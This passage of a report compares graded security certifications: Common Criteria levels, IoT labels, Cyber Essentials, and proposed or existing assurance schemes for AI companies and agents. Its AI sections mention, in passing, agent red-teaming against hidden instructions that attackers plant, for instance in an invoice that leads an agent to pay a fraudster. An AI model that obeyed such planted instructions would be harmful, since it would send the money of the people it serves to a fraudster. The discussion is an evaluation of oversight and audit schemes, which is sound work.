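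In Johnson and colleagues' experiment, participants would pay extra for every label except the G, which lowered the price they would pay by £3 to £12. For an A, a D or the seal, the extra was between 27% and 63% of what they would pay for premium features. They would pay about £48 for premium features on a security camera, so one of these labels might be worth roughly £13 to £30 there. The label with good facts was worth about as much as premium features, except on TVs. The purchases were hypothetical, and people tend to say they would pay more than they actually would.

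Of the 250 people who commented on the graded label, 48% wanted more explanation, such as what the grades meant or how security was measured. Only 4%, about ten people, asked how the label was accredited, for example whether the maker had assigned its own grade.

Caven and colleagues tested whether labels help people find the most secure product. They showed 500 Americans sets of four cameras, light bulbs or thermostats, without explaining the labels.

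| Label | Share who picked the most secure of four products | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Five-lock rating, similar to five stars | 88% | 19.0 seconds |
| List of facts, similar to a nutrition label | 52% | 47.9 seconds |
| Graded shield, Bronze to Diamond | 46% | 19.8 seconds |
| Pass-or-fail seal | 21% | 22.3 seconds |

The seal did no better than the 25% expected from guessing, which is unsurprising because it looks the same on every product that passes. The graded shield did better, but more than half the choices were still wrong, perhaps because people were unsure how the grades ranked. The five-lock rating did by far the best, although Caven and colleagues had designed it themselves.

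Two of the labels had a code that participants could scan for details. Participants saw these codes about 12,000 times and opened the linked pages 42 times. This gives little reason to expect that people will look up the document behind a grade, although shoppers might scan codes more often than participants did, because scanning a code during an online survey is awkward.

In July and August 2021, almost 6,000 people took part in an online shopping exercise run by the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government (BETA). A shield with four grades made them 19 percentage points more likely to choose a device, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025). Labels that only gave the date when security updates would end made them 13 or 14 points more likely to do so. But BETA's *Stay Smart* reports that participants generally understood the date labels better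 than the shield.

Evidence from real sales is more limited. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) found signs that affordable devices sell better when shoppers can see relevant security and privacy information at the point of purchase, but the cause is unclear.

### Why the number travels without the claim

A buyer can sort a list of products by EAL in seconds, but sorting them by the claims in their security targets would take days and might not produce a sensible order. For example, there is no common scale for comparing a firewall that resists outside attackers with a database that keeps users out of each other's files. A product's level therefore helps a buyer choose only between products that make similar claims.

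Vendors' brochures make the problem worse. A writer on GovLoop, a website for people who work in government, says vendors typically quote the EAL and leave out the profile. The writer calls an EAL on its own "effectively meaningless" unless it has a plus sign, and doesn't know why vendors omit the profile, since adding a few initials would be easy. Reading the documents properly takes several hours.

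People who write advice on certification disagree even about what the plus sign means, so purchasing officers can hardly be expected to read it correctly. The GovLoop writer thinks it means that the vendor has promised timely security patches. Rich (2008), in *Is Common Criteria Certification Worth Anything?*, takes it to mean that the evaluation usually included some more advanced criteria. Rich is closer, because a plus sign can mark any addition to the standard package.

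Buyers may also assume that a level covers the whole product, as most IBM 4758 customers reportedly did. Janovsky and colleagues believe that end users generally expect this, though they did not survey any. They give the example of a network camera whose certification report stated that attackers had "no chance to connect any malicious devices" to its local network, so the evaluators probably never tested the camera's network connection.

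### When EAL2 is the better buy

Suppose a hospital wants cameras for its corridors, where visitors could plug a laptop into a network socket. Two hypothetical products are on offer.

| | Camera A, EAL4 | Camera B, EAL2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor claims | Only administrators who log in can change the settings | The same, and outsiders on the network cannot watch or alter the video |
| What the evaluation assumes | No attacker can reach the network | Attackers can reach the network |
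| What the laboratory examined | The log-in, including its source code | The log-in and the video connection, without the source code |

Camera B meets a demanding protection profile, while camera A meets only a modest claim that its own vendor wrote. An officer who sorts by level will buy camera A because its level is higher, although nobody has checked whether a visitor with a laptop can watch its video.

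Invented figures can illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose an attacker's chance of breaking a function is 50% if no laboratory examined it, 20% if one examined it at EAL2 and 10% if one examined it at EAL4. An attacker on the hospital's network succeeds by breaking either the log-in or the video connection. If the two fail independently, the chance of a successful attack is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5) = 55% for camera A and 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36% for camera B.

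The answer changes if the hospital puts the cameras on a separate, locked network, so that only the log-in matters. Camera A's risk is then 10% and camera B's 20%, so the higher level is worth having. If the hospital expects skilled attackers on an open network, neither certificate is enough, and it should look for a camera that meets the demanding profile at a higher level.

### Buyers who set the level themselves

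Passport authorities and banks avoid this problem by choosing a profile for their chips that sets both the claims and the level. EMVCo, a standards body owned by the large card networks, also runs the payment card industry's own certification framework. The US Defense Department required vendors to base their security targets on an approved profile wherever one existed.

Suitable profiles written by specialists are a good reply to the complaint that buyers only tick boxes. With such a profile, a buyer who knows nothing about assurance can tick the box and still get a suitable product. People made a similar point four times in Larsen and colleagues' interviews, saying that not everyone has to be an expert because one knowledgeable person can advise a group.

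Expert buyers differ from the rest mainly in scale. If a specialist review costs $50,000, it adds half a cent per chip for an authority that orders ten million passport chips. For a hospital that needs one firewall, the review could cost more than the firewall. A large buyer can also refuse a product and expect the vendor to change it, while a small one has to choose from what is already on the list.

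Smaller buyers can use experts' profiles only if those profiles were written for similar needs. In 2006, Larsen and colleagues found that the National Security Agency had written profiles for national security systems, but nobody had developed profiles for more modest needs. A hospital could have used a national security profile or relied on the vendor's own claims.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a good result either. Visa approved the British card terminals that researchers later tapped with a paperclip, but cardholders had more to lose from an insecure terminal than Visa did. A passport authority has more reason to be careful, because it would have to deal with forged passports itself.

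A strict buyer may also apply its rule too narrowly. A commenter on Rich's article had seen huge federal contracts require EAL5, which shut out many vendors. The commenter took the level partly as a sign that a vendor had enough money and commitment to stay in business. But the requirement mostly applied only to the operating system, and someone could usually add a router with no certificate.

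## Are products certified at higher tiers more secure?

Laboratories examine more evidence at a higher EAL, so they should catch more flaws before a product goes on sale. This is hard to test because researchers can count only the flaws that people find and report later.

Janovsky and colleagues at Masaryk University wrote a program called sec-certs to make this comparison. It matches Common Criteria certificates to the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists publicly reported flaws, their severity and the products they affect.

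### Known flaws in 5,356 certified products

The program read the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and looked for database entries with the same vendor, a similar product name and a matching version number. It found an entry for 684 certificates and at least one known flaw for 362. The flaws were much like those in open-source software. The most common was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

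Janovsky and colleagues left smartcards out of the rest of the analysis because that industry rarely reports flaws to the database. This is a large omission, since smartcards make up 72% of the active certificates at EAL4 or above, according to a follow-up study, *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024).

For the other products, the team calculated rank correlations, which compare two orderings of the same products. A rank correlation is 1 if the orderings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If higher levels go with better security, the correlations should be clearly negative. The team counted only flaws that became public while the certificate was valid.

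| What the certificate grades | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Configuration management, scope | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Configuration management, capabilities | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
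| Procedure for fixing flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's EAL therefore barely predicts how many flaws people later found in it. If there were no link, chance would produce a figure at least as negative as −0.02 about one time in six (p = 0.16). The link with severity is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is moderate. Squaring −0.28 gives about 0.08, so EAL accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity rankings.

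Some of the individual requirements that make up an EAL were linked slightly more strongly to severity than the EAL itself. The strongest link was with configuration management, which is the vendor's control over versions of its code and documents and over who changes them. But judging by the p-values, the severity figures for EAL, configuration management and vulnerability assessment are each based on only about 180 products, so the gap between −0.28 and −0.35 could easily be chance.

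The last row looks odd, because products with a more demanding procedure for fixing flaws had slightly more severe flaws. The team tested only for negative correlations, so this may be noise. If it is real, vendors with a good procedure may publish more of their serious flaws.

### Why the true link could be weaker or stronger

Two of the researchers checked the program's matches for 100 certificates and found that 89% were correct. Random mismatches would tend to weaken the measured correlations, so the true ones may be somewhat stronger.

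Unreported flaws are a bigger problem. Thousands of people look for flaws in a popular operating system, while an obscure device may have no reported flaws because nobody has looked. The program also counts flaws in parts of a product outside the certified scope, which a laboratory had no reason to examine. That would make evaluation look less effective than it was.

Different kinds of product are also certified at different levels. A data diode at EAL7 does one simple job, whereas an operating system at EAL4 does thousands of complicated ones. If the diode has fewer serious flaws, that may be more because it is simple than because of its evaluation. Comparing only products of the same kind, such as firewalls with firewalls, would be fairer, but the sample has so few flawed products that the groups would be very small.

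### How evaluators score an attack

Vulnerability assessment is the part of an evaluation in which the laboratory looks for weaknesses in the product and tries to exploit them. The Common Criteria grade it under the label AVA_VAN, and the grade sets the attack potential that the product must resist.

To decide whether an attack is within a given attacker's reach, the evaluator scores it on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that it takes. A higher total means a harder attack. Here is how the scoring might work for a flaw in a hospital's network camera, with illustrative points:

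| Factor | What the attack takes | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public documents only | 0 |
| Access | A network socket in a corridor | 1 |
| Equipment | An ordinary laptop | 0 |
| **Total** | | **11** |

Suppose a "basic" attacker can carry out attacks rated below 10 points, and an "enhanced-basic" attacker can carry out those rated below 14. EAL2 assumes the basic attacker, so the camera can pass even though the laboratory knows how to break into it. The camera fails at EAL4, which assumes the enhanced-basic attacker.

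The score can also drop after the vendor has its certificate. If someone publishes a program that carries out the attack, a beginner can do it in an afternoon. Time and expertise then add no points, and the total falls from 11 to 1. The camera would then fail at EAL2 as well, but its certificate would look the same.

### What evaluators missed in certified chips

Smartcards and similar chips are a harder test of whether evaluation works, because vendors certify 97% of smartcards at EAL4 or higher. Janovsky and colleagues re-examined four well-known attacks on certified chips. Each attack could reveal a secret key. The dates below come from certificate and flaw numbers, so the gaps between them are approximate.

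| Attack | What the evaluation missed | Certified | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Infineon's software generated weak keys for RSA, a common encryption method | 2012 | 2017 | 5 years |
| TPM-Fail | The time an STMicroelectronics chip took to sign data gave away its key | 2018 | 2019 | 1 year |
| Minerva | An Athena smartcard had the same kind of timing leak | 2012 | 2019 | 7 years |
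| Side Journey to Titan | Electromagnetic signals from an NXP chip gave away its key | 2010 | 2021 | 11 years |

ROCA is the most awkward case for the laboratories. Once people knew what to look for, they could recognise the weak keys from the public keys alone, without having a chip. That judgement relies partly on hindsight, but the chip's main purpose was to protect keys, so the flaw affected a central function of the product.

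In the Minerva case, the card used a cryptographic library that had its own certificate. The library's documents described a secure set of functions and a fast set with no protection against this type of leak. The card's developers probably used the fast set by mistake. Both the library and the card had been through an evaluation, and the error was in how the card used the library.

Such reuse is common. In their follow-up study, Janovsky and colleagues found that 62% of smartcard certificates rely on another certified component. The component with the most dependents is an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, which 77 certified products rely on directly or through other components. Reusing an earlier evaluation saves a good deal of work, but anything the earlier evaluators missed carries over. The German and Dutch schemes limit this risk by requiring a fresh evaluation of the oldest certificate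 in a chain of dependent certificates every 18 months.

The certificates were also little help in identifying who was affected. Estonia's identity cards contained a chip with the ROCA flaw. A memo about the flaw went to all EU members in June 2017, but it named a company that built products on the chip, not Infineon. The Estonian government learned that its cards were affected only in early September, shortly before elections in which people could use them to vote online.

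Four famous attacks aren't enough to estimate how often evaluations fail, given that there are about 1,750 smartcard certificates. Specialists also needed considerable effort to find these flaws. The researchers behind the Titan attack thought it so hard to attack a protected chip directly that they first practised on a similar card they had more control over. High-level evaluation may well have removed many easier flaws, but we can't confirm this from the public record, which lists only two flaws for the whole smartcard category.

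### 121 gaps in the argument

An evaluation can also miss a flaw because the standard does not require the evidence that would reveal it. Graydon and Kelly (2013), in *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, looked for such gaps in the 2009 edition of the Common Criteria. They wrote out the standard's requirements as an argument that a product "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets". Graydon then checked each step for unstated assumptions, vague terms and missing evidence.

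He found 173 possible problems and discarded 52 of them, mostly because they came from his own reconstruction of the argument. Of the remaining 121, 60 were about missing or inadequate evidence, 28 about misleading or inadequate explanations, and 33 mainly about vague wording.

Some of the gaps affect even the highest levels. EAL7 requires a mathematical proof that the design matches its specification, but the standard did not require anyone to check the proof with software or to show that the tools used for it were reliable. No level required the vendor to measure how much of its code the tests covered, although developers of aircraft software do this routinely. At EAL4 and above, the laboratory sees the source code, but the standard did not require complete evidence that the product on sale was built from that code.

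The standard also required vendors to explain why they had chosen their level of assurance. The evaluators' manual allowed any explanation that did not obviously contradict the rest of the security target. Nobody had to judge whether the level was high enough for the product's intended use, though a buyer might easily assume that somebody had.

The count of 121 is a poor measure of how bad the standard is, because one analyst who was not a security specialist produced it in several weeks, and a vague word counts as much as a missing test. Graydon and Kelly also judged the standard without its manual, and they accept that experienced evaluators might apply it well despite its flaws. Their study shows that a product could pass every required check and still be insecure, but not how often that happens.

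### After a flaw comes to light

A vendor that makes a small change to a certified product can ask for a maintenance update, which extends the certificate without a full new evaluation. This would be a natural way to fix flaws. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that followed the discovery of a flaw and found three causes for concern.

One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions to keep it switched off. Another came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was first certified. Several more included the claim that the flaws were outside the certified scope, but the reasoning was in a report that the public can't read.

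The sample is small because few vendors use maintenance updates. Only about 40 certificates had both a known flaw and a maintenance update, according to sec-certs' *Vulnerability analysis*, the code behind the study. Other vendors may have fixed their products without updating the certificate, leaving customers to choose between the certified version and the repaired one.

Certificates also rarely seem to end because of a flaw. Forty-three certificates were valid for less than a year, which suggests that someone withdrew them early, but only two of them belonged to products with a known flaw.

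### Evidence that a basic tier can help

Cyber Essentials, the British scheme for organisations, is much less ambitious than the Common Criteria. Its five controls are firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. At the basic tier, no assessor tests them. Even so, there is better evidence that Cyber Essentials prevents harm than that most EALs do.

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the five Cyber Essentials controls could have stopped 45 real breaches, reconstructed from a security company's reports. For each breach, it drew a tree of the events that led to it and marked the points where a control could have stopped the attacker. The five controls could have stopped most attacks at an early stage. Once attackers were further inside, organisations often also needed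 backups, staff training or monitoring.

*A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It compared studies of many security measures and found that reducing the number of systems exposed to attack was consistently the most effective, followed by installing updates quickly. Cyber Essentials requires both, at least in a basic form.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the British government, cites a 2015 study of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet, and says the scheme's controls mitigated 99% of them. Badva and colleagues report from the same study that the controls completely mitigated 131 of the 200, or about 66%. The 99% figure probably includes partial mitigation. In a later study of 20 small firms, the controls fully mitigated 69% of the flaws and partly mitigated another 29%.

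All these studies ask what the controls would do if an organisation had them in place. Insurance claims are closer to what actually happens, and the reported differences are large:

- NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to make a claim on their cyber insurance.
- The centre's review for the following year, as Pye Tait Consulting quotes it, gives 80% fewer claims than from organisations with the same policy but no certificate.
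- IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, from the company that runs the scheme, gives 92% fewer claims.

The published figures imply that for every 100 claims made by uncertified firms, the same number of certified firms made about 40, then 20, then 8 over two years. The five controls are very unlikely to have become that much more effective in that time. The figures may cover different groups of firms, or rest on so few claims that they vary widely from year to year. The bodies that published them also promote the scheme.

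### How much could selection explain?

Firms that seek a certificate may already have been more careful, and so would have made fewer claims even without it. Some evidence supports this. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024 (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million). When Pye Tait Consulting asked certified organisations how far they would have adopted each control anyway, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Organisations may overstate this, but if their answers are even roughly right, the certificate changed little.

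Selection alone could make certified firms look much more secure. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 1% of years, careless firms make one in 5%, and certification has no effect. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, the claim rates are 1.4% for certified firms and 4.2% for the others. Certified firms then make 67% fewer claims, a larger difference than the 2022 figure.

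The 92% figure is harder to explain by selection alone. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless firms would have to claim at least 12.5 times as often. Many uncertified firms are also careful. In a 2023 government survey, a fifth of businesses said they had all five controls. So selection could explain much of the difference, but probably not all of the 92%, unless something else also kept claims down. For example, some firms receive free insurance with their certificate and may not think to use it.

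Firms that had to certify would be a better test. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of organisations said they got their first certificate mainly because a government contract required it, which was the most common main reason. These firms didn't certify out of caution, although government contractors may differ from other firms in other ways. Pye Tait Consulting did not try to measure successful attacks, because they are infrequent and firms may not disclose them. It also could not match certified organisations with similar uncertified ones.

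IASME also reports on St James's Place, a British wealth manager that requires all the partner firms in its network to hold the higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus. The company says security incidents fell by around 80%. Because certification was mandatory, the drop can't be explained by more careful firms choosing to certify. But the company reports no comparison group, and it probably tightened other security measures at the same time.

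Better evidence may come soon. The scheme issued a record 61,430 certificates in its latest year (Muncaster, 2026, *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*). In November 2026 the government cut the price by 75% for small and medium-sized firms and let some large companies refer their suppliers for free certification (DCMS, 2026, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*). Both changes should bring in firms that would not otherwise have certified. If these firms' claims fall after they certify, it will be much harder to attribute the difference to selection.

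### Which parts of an evaluation seem to matter?

Outside smartcards, products certified at a higher EAL have had somewhat less severe known flaws, but not noticeably fewer. A buyer who chooses EAL4 over EAL2 for the level alone can therefore expect a small benefit at most. There is too little public data to tell whether smartcards certified at higher levels are more secure.

Vulnerability assessment would be a sensible first choice if only some parts of an evaluation could be kept. It had one of the stronger links with the severity of flaws, and it is the part in which someone attacks the product. Test coverage and configuration management had links about as strong. It is less clear why configuration management, which includes controlling versions of documents, would prevent severe flaws. The most likely reason for its link is that well-run companies do it anyway. A badly run company that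 adopted it to pass an evaluation might gain much less.

These requirements also rise together from one EAL to the next, so the correlations can't separate their effects. A fairer test would compare products of one type, such as firewalls, that meet the same protection profile but underwent different grades of vulnerability assessment.

The evidence for Cyber Essentials is mostly about the controls it requires, not how carefully anyone checks them. The published claims figures compare certified organisations with uncertified ones. Both tiers require the same five controls, which offers a rare chance to measure the value of checking alone. An insurer could compare claims from firms of similar size and industry at the two tiers. If firms with Plus made no fewer claims, the assessor's visit would be adding little to the questionnaire.

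## Which graded schemes exist for AI agents and their developers?

By late 2026 a vendor could get a certificate for an AI agent, but most of the schemes with several levels were still proposals. Some of these schemes cover the company that develops an AI model, some cover an agent that a vendor sells, and some cover an agent as one organisation has set it up. A hospital choosing an invoice agent would mostly need the last kind, because two hospitals can supervise the same agent very differently.

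### Four levels of audit for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal, a set of four AI Assurance Levels. The levels apply to audits of "frontier" developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available. The auditor checks a company's claims about misuse of its systems, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

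| Level | Duration | Access | What the audit can detect | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system from the outside, with its safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
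| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's internals; training and computing records; staff interviews | Negligence; departures from policy in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1,000,000 or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
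| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates loose and very uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was at least very difficult and level 4 was infeasible. They suggested that with large investments, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

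A level 1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion after three weeks of tests would be "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call this an audit, but they think it still adds meaningful evidence to a company's self-assessment.

At level 2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. For example, it repeats some of the company's own tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and checks that the model it examines is the one customers use. But it still assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. Only level 4 is meant to withstand a well-funded company that is strongly motivated to cheat.

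Higher levels also widen the audit. Level 1 covers one system, level 2 adds the company's broader practices, and level 3 covers everything the company does unless there is a reason to exclude it. A firewall vendor can get a high EAL for a small part of its product, but an AI company could not easily narrow a level 3 audit in the same way.

The rules on independence become stricter too. A level 1 auditor only has to make standard conflict-of-interest disclosures. Level 2 adds waiting periods for staff who move between the auditor and the company, and limits the auditor's dependence on a single client. From level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. So at levels 1 and 2, the two that looked achievable in 2026, the company could still be the auditor's customer, as vendors are under the Common Criteria.

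Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which might win business if companies adopted it. That doesn't make the levels wrong, and the proposal lists in detail what each audit would miss, which is unusually frank for a proposed certificate.

These levels grade audits of companies, not the oversight of one deployed agent. If the hospital's invoice agent runs on a model from a company with a level 2 audit, the hospital has some reason to trust the company's safety tests and security. But the audit doesn't show whether the hospital's own clerks read the payments they approve, or whether anyone has limited what the agent can spend.

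### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, is much closer to what the hospital needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that certifies, audits and insures agents, created the standard, and companies already hold certificates for it. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) says certification requires quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent to find its weaknesses, and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls.

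Outside firms do part of the certification work. BSI, the British standards and certification body, audits the applicant's governance, policies and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The standard requires human review of outputs that the system flags, so an auditor also examines oversight.

AIUC-1 has no levels, so a vendor can't save money by choosing a lower tier, but it may still be able to choose which agent to submit. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG obtained a certificate for its aIQ Capture platform after more than 900 technical tests. The tests covered invented answers, harmful content and hidden instructions planted by an attacker, among other things, and revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. These results are useful evidence about aIQ Capture, but not about KPMG's other agents. The AI coding companies Cursor and Lovable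 have also received certificates.

AIUC's many roles could be a strength or a weakness. An insurer loses money when an agent it has insured causes damage, so AIUC has an incentive to want demanding tests. A laboratory that only collects fees lacks that incentive. But AIUC also wants companies to adopt its standard, and an insurer can limit its losses with exclusions and caps instead of stricter tests. AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, whereas separate accreditation bodies do this for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI.

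An auditor can start auditing before its accreditation is complete. Sensiba, another accounting firm, announced that it had provisional accreditation while it was undergoing a "witness audit", in which an observer assesses the auditor's work. A buyer might want to know whether an auditor had full or provisional accreditation when it issued a certificate.

### The joint offering with the accountants

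In October 2026 AIUC joined with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, which sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, on an AI assurance certification. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

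Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because they cover different things. SOC 2 covers a company's general controls, such as who can access customers' data, while AIUC-1 covers risks specific to agents, such as an agent obeying an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. A vendor with excellent database controls could still have an agent that pays fraudulent invoices.

A buyer will still have to read both parts. A second certificate would not fix a SOC 2 report like those Delve's customers allegedly received. The SOC 2 criteria may also change soon, as the AICPA is taking comments on a proposed update until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

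### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance has extended STAR, its public registry of cloud providers, to AI as STAR for AI, with a separate list of controls called the AI Controls Matrix. As in the older cloud programme, the cheapest way for a provider to be listed is to answer a questionnaire about its own controls. The registry also accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which outside auditors issue.

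Since June 2026, companies on the registry that have an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to add its mark to their listing. The Cloud Security Alliance says this will help buyers identify "providers that have demonstrated safe, secure, and reliable AI agents".

That wording is broader than the certificate, because the listing is for a provider but the tests are of an agent. A provider with ten agents might have certified only one, and a hurried buyer could assume the mark covers all ten, much as banks reportedly assumed the IBM 4758's rating covered its software. The Alliance also contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, so its praise is not independent.

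A single listing can now show a provider's self-reported answers, a certificate for how the provider manages AI and a certificate for an agent. Each is useful to some people, but they cover different things, so having all three doesn't put a provider at a higher level of a single scheme.

### CAGE-1 and what an agent may do

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a way for organisations to decide whether an AI agent is ready to use. It has two scales, both numbered 0 to 4. The first gives the whole agent a readiness level, which is tied to the actions the agent may take. The second scores the maturity of the agent's controls in 12 areas, including identity, policy, memory, tools, human oversight and behaviour when something fails.

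| Number | Readiness of the agent | Maturity of one control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Experimental: runs only in a test environment | Uncontrolled: absent, unknown or unmanaged |
| 1 | Assisted: finds and summarises information but cannot act | Manual: depends on people |
| 2 | Supervised: prepares actions that a person must approve | Defined: documented but not consistently automated |
| 3 | Controlled: takes limited actions within set boundaries | Enforced: software applies it while the agent runs |
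| 4 | Assured: runs approved workflows, with monitoring, records and periodic reviews | Assured: enforced and monitored, with records that allow a replay |

These scales are easy to confuse. An agent at readiness level 2 waits for human approval. This control scores only 1 for maturity if only office procedure enforces the wait, but it can score 3 or 4 if software blocks every payment that lacks an approval. Sure recommends a maturity score of at least 3 in high-risk areas before an agent goes into production.

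One of Sure's examples closely resembles the hospital's invoice agent. An employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may request payments, but those over $50,000 need approval from finance, which nobody has given. The agent prepares the payment, and its memory includes an earlier payment to this supplier. A well-controlled system still holds the payment, refers it to an approver and records which rule applied. Once finance approves, the system repeats the check and lets the payment through.

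Sure calls this "Prebind Assurance", meaning proof that the controls held before the action took effect. The distinction is useful for oversight because even a perfect log of a fraudulent payment does not recover the money. But the example is invented, including its scores, which rise from 1 or 2 to 4 once the controls are in place. Sure has not yet shown that organisations with higher scores lose less money.

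The human-oversight score measures whether approval and review points are in the right places, not how many bad payments the approver catches. An organisation could put a clerk at the right point in the process and get a good score even if the clerk approves everything.

Sure describes CAGE-1 as a framework, not a product certification, and nobody issues certificates for it. The organisation that uses the agent would normally do the scoring. It would therefore be strange to accuse a company of choosing the lowest tier. Sure advises most organisations to begin at readiness levels 1 and 2, where the agent can do the least harm.

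### Keeping autonomy apart from evidence

A September 2026 working draft avoids the confusion by grading autonomy and evidence separately. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard document for each agent that a bank or insurer has deployed. It states four things:

- how much the agent does on its own, from T0 (it only reads or suggests) to T4 (it acts within fixed limits without approval)
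- the setting in which it works, such as payments or the detection of financial crime
- which kinds of action it may and may not take
- which controls contain it

The evidence for that claim has its own level. At level 1, the institution compiles its documents and settings, and a named person signs the result. Nobody runs any tests, so the profile amounts to "This is what we believe we have deployed". Level 2 requires the institution to test the agent in its own environment, and level 3 requires a qualified independent assessor to run the tests. Hsu and colleagues cite the Common Criteria's levels as a precedent.

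Each of the four parts can have its own evidence level, and the headline level is the lowest of them. Suppose an assessor has verified an invoice agent's setting, actions and controls (level 3), but the bank has only stated that people approve every payment (level 1). The headline level is then 1, so the bank can't use thorough testing of the other three parts to hide that nobody has examined its approvers.

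Hsu and colleagues also assign the autonomy tier based on what people do rather than on the agent's settings. An agent whose actions all need approval would normally be at T2, but it moves to T3 if the records show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, because in practice it is working with less supervision. Few other schemes consider the approver's attention when assigning a grade.

Listing an agent's actions separately from its autonomy is useful because autonomy alone can be a misleading measure of risk. An agent that reads documents all night unsupervised is more autonomous than one that drafts a bank transfer that a person can approve with one click, but it may be less dangerous. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into 12 classes, largely by how hard they are to undo, and classify the release of funds as irreversible.

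Many agents would need such a profile. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 BNY employees are building agents on the bank's internal platform. They therefore suggest giving the platform its own profile that limits what any agent built there can do. An assessor could verify the platform at level 3 and leave the individual agents at level 1. This should save a lot of work, but a weakness in the platform would affect every agent on it, just as the flaw in the Infineon chip affected many certified smartcards.

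The profile shares a limitation with the Common Criteria. It records which controls a bank has chosen and checks that they are real, but leaves the choice to the bank and its regulators. Unless a failed safety requirement blocks it, a level 3 profile could be an accurate, independently verified description of fairly weak oversight, and a supplier who sees only "level 3" would not know the oversight was weak.

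### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one group of requirements for "high-risk" systems and has no oversight tiers. High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs would be high-risk, but one that pays a hospital's suppliers probably would not.

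Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

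The measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The Act doesn't specify how to measure autonomy or what share of errors a human overseer should catch. Hsu and colleagues similarly criticize the law for requiring human oversight without defining a scale of autonomy, and for leaving the deployed system's reliability unmeasured.

Most providers may check their own work. Article 43 gives three main routes:

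- For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself and no outside body takes part.
- For biometric systems, such as face recognition, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise it needs a "notified body", an independent assessor that a government has designated.
- For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the provider follows the procedure for that product, which often includes a notified body.

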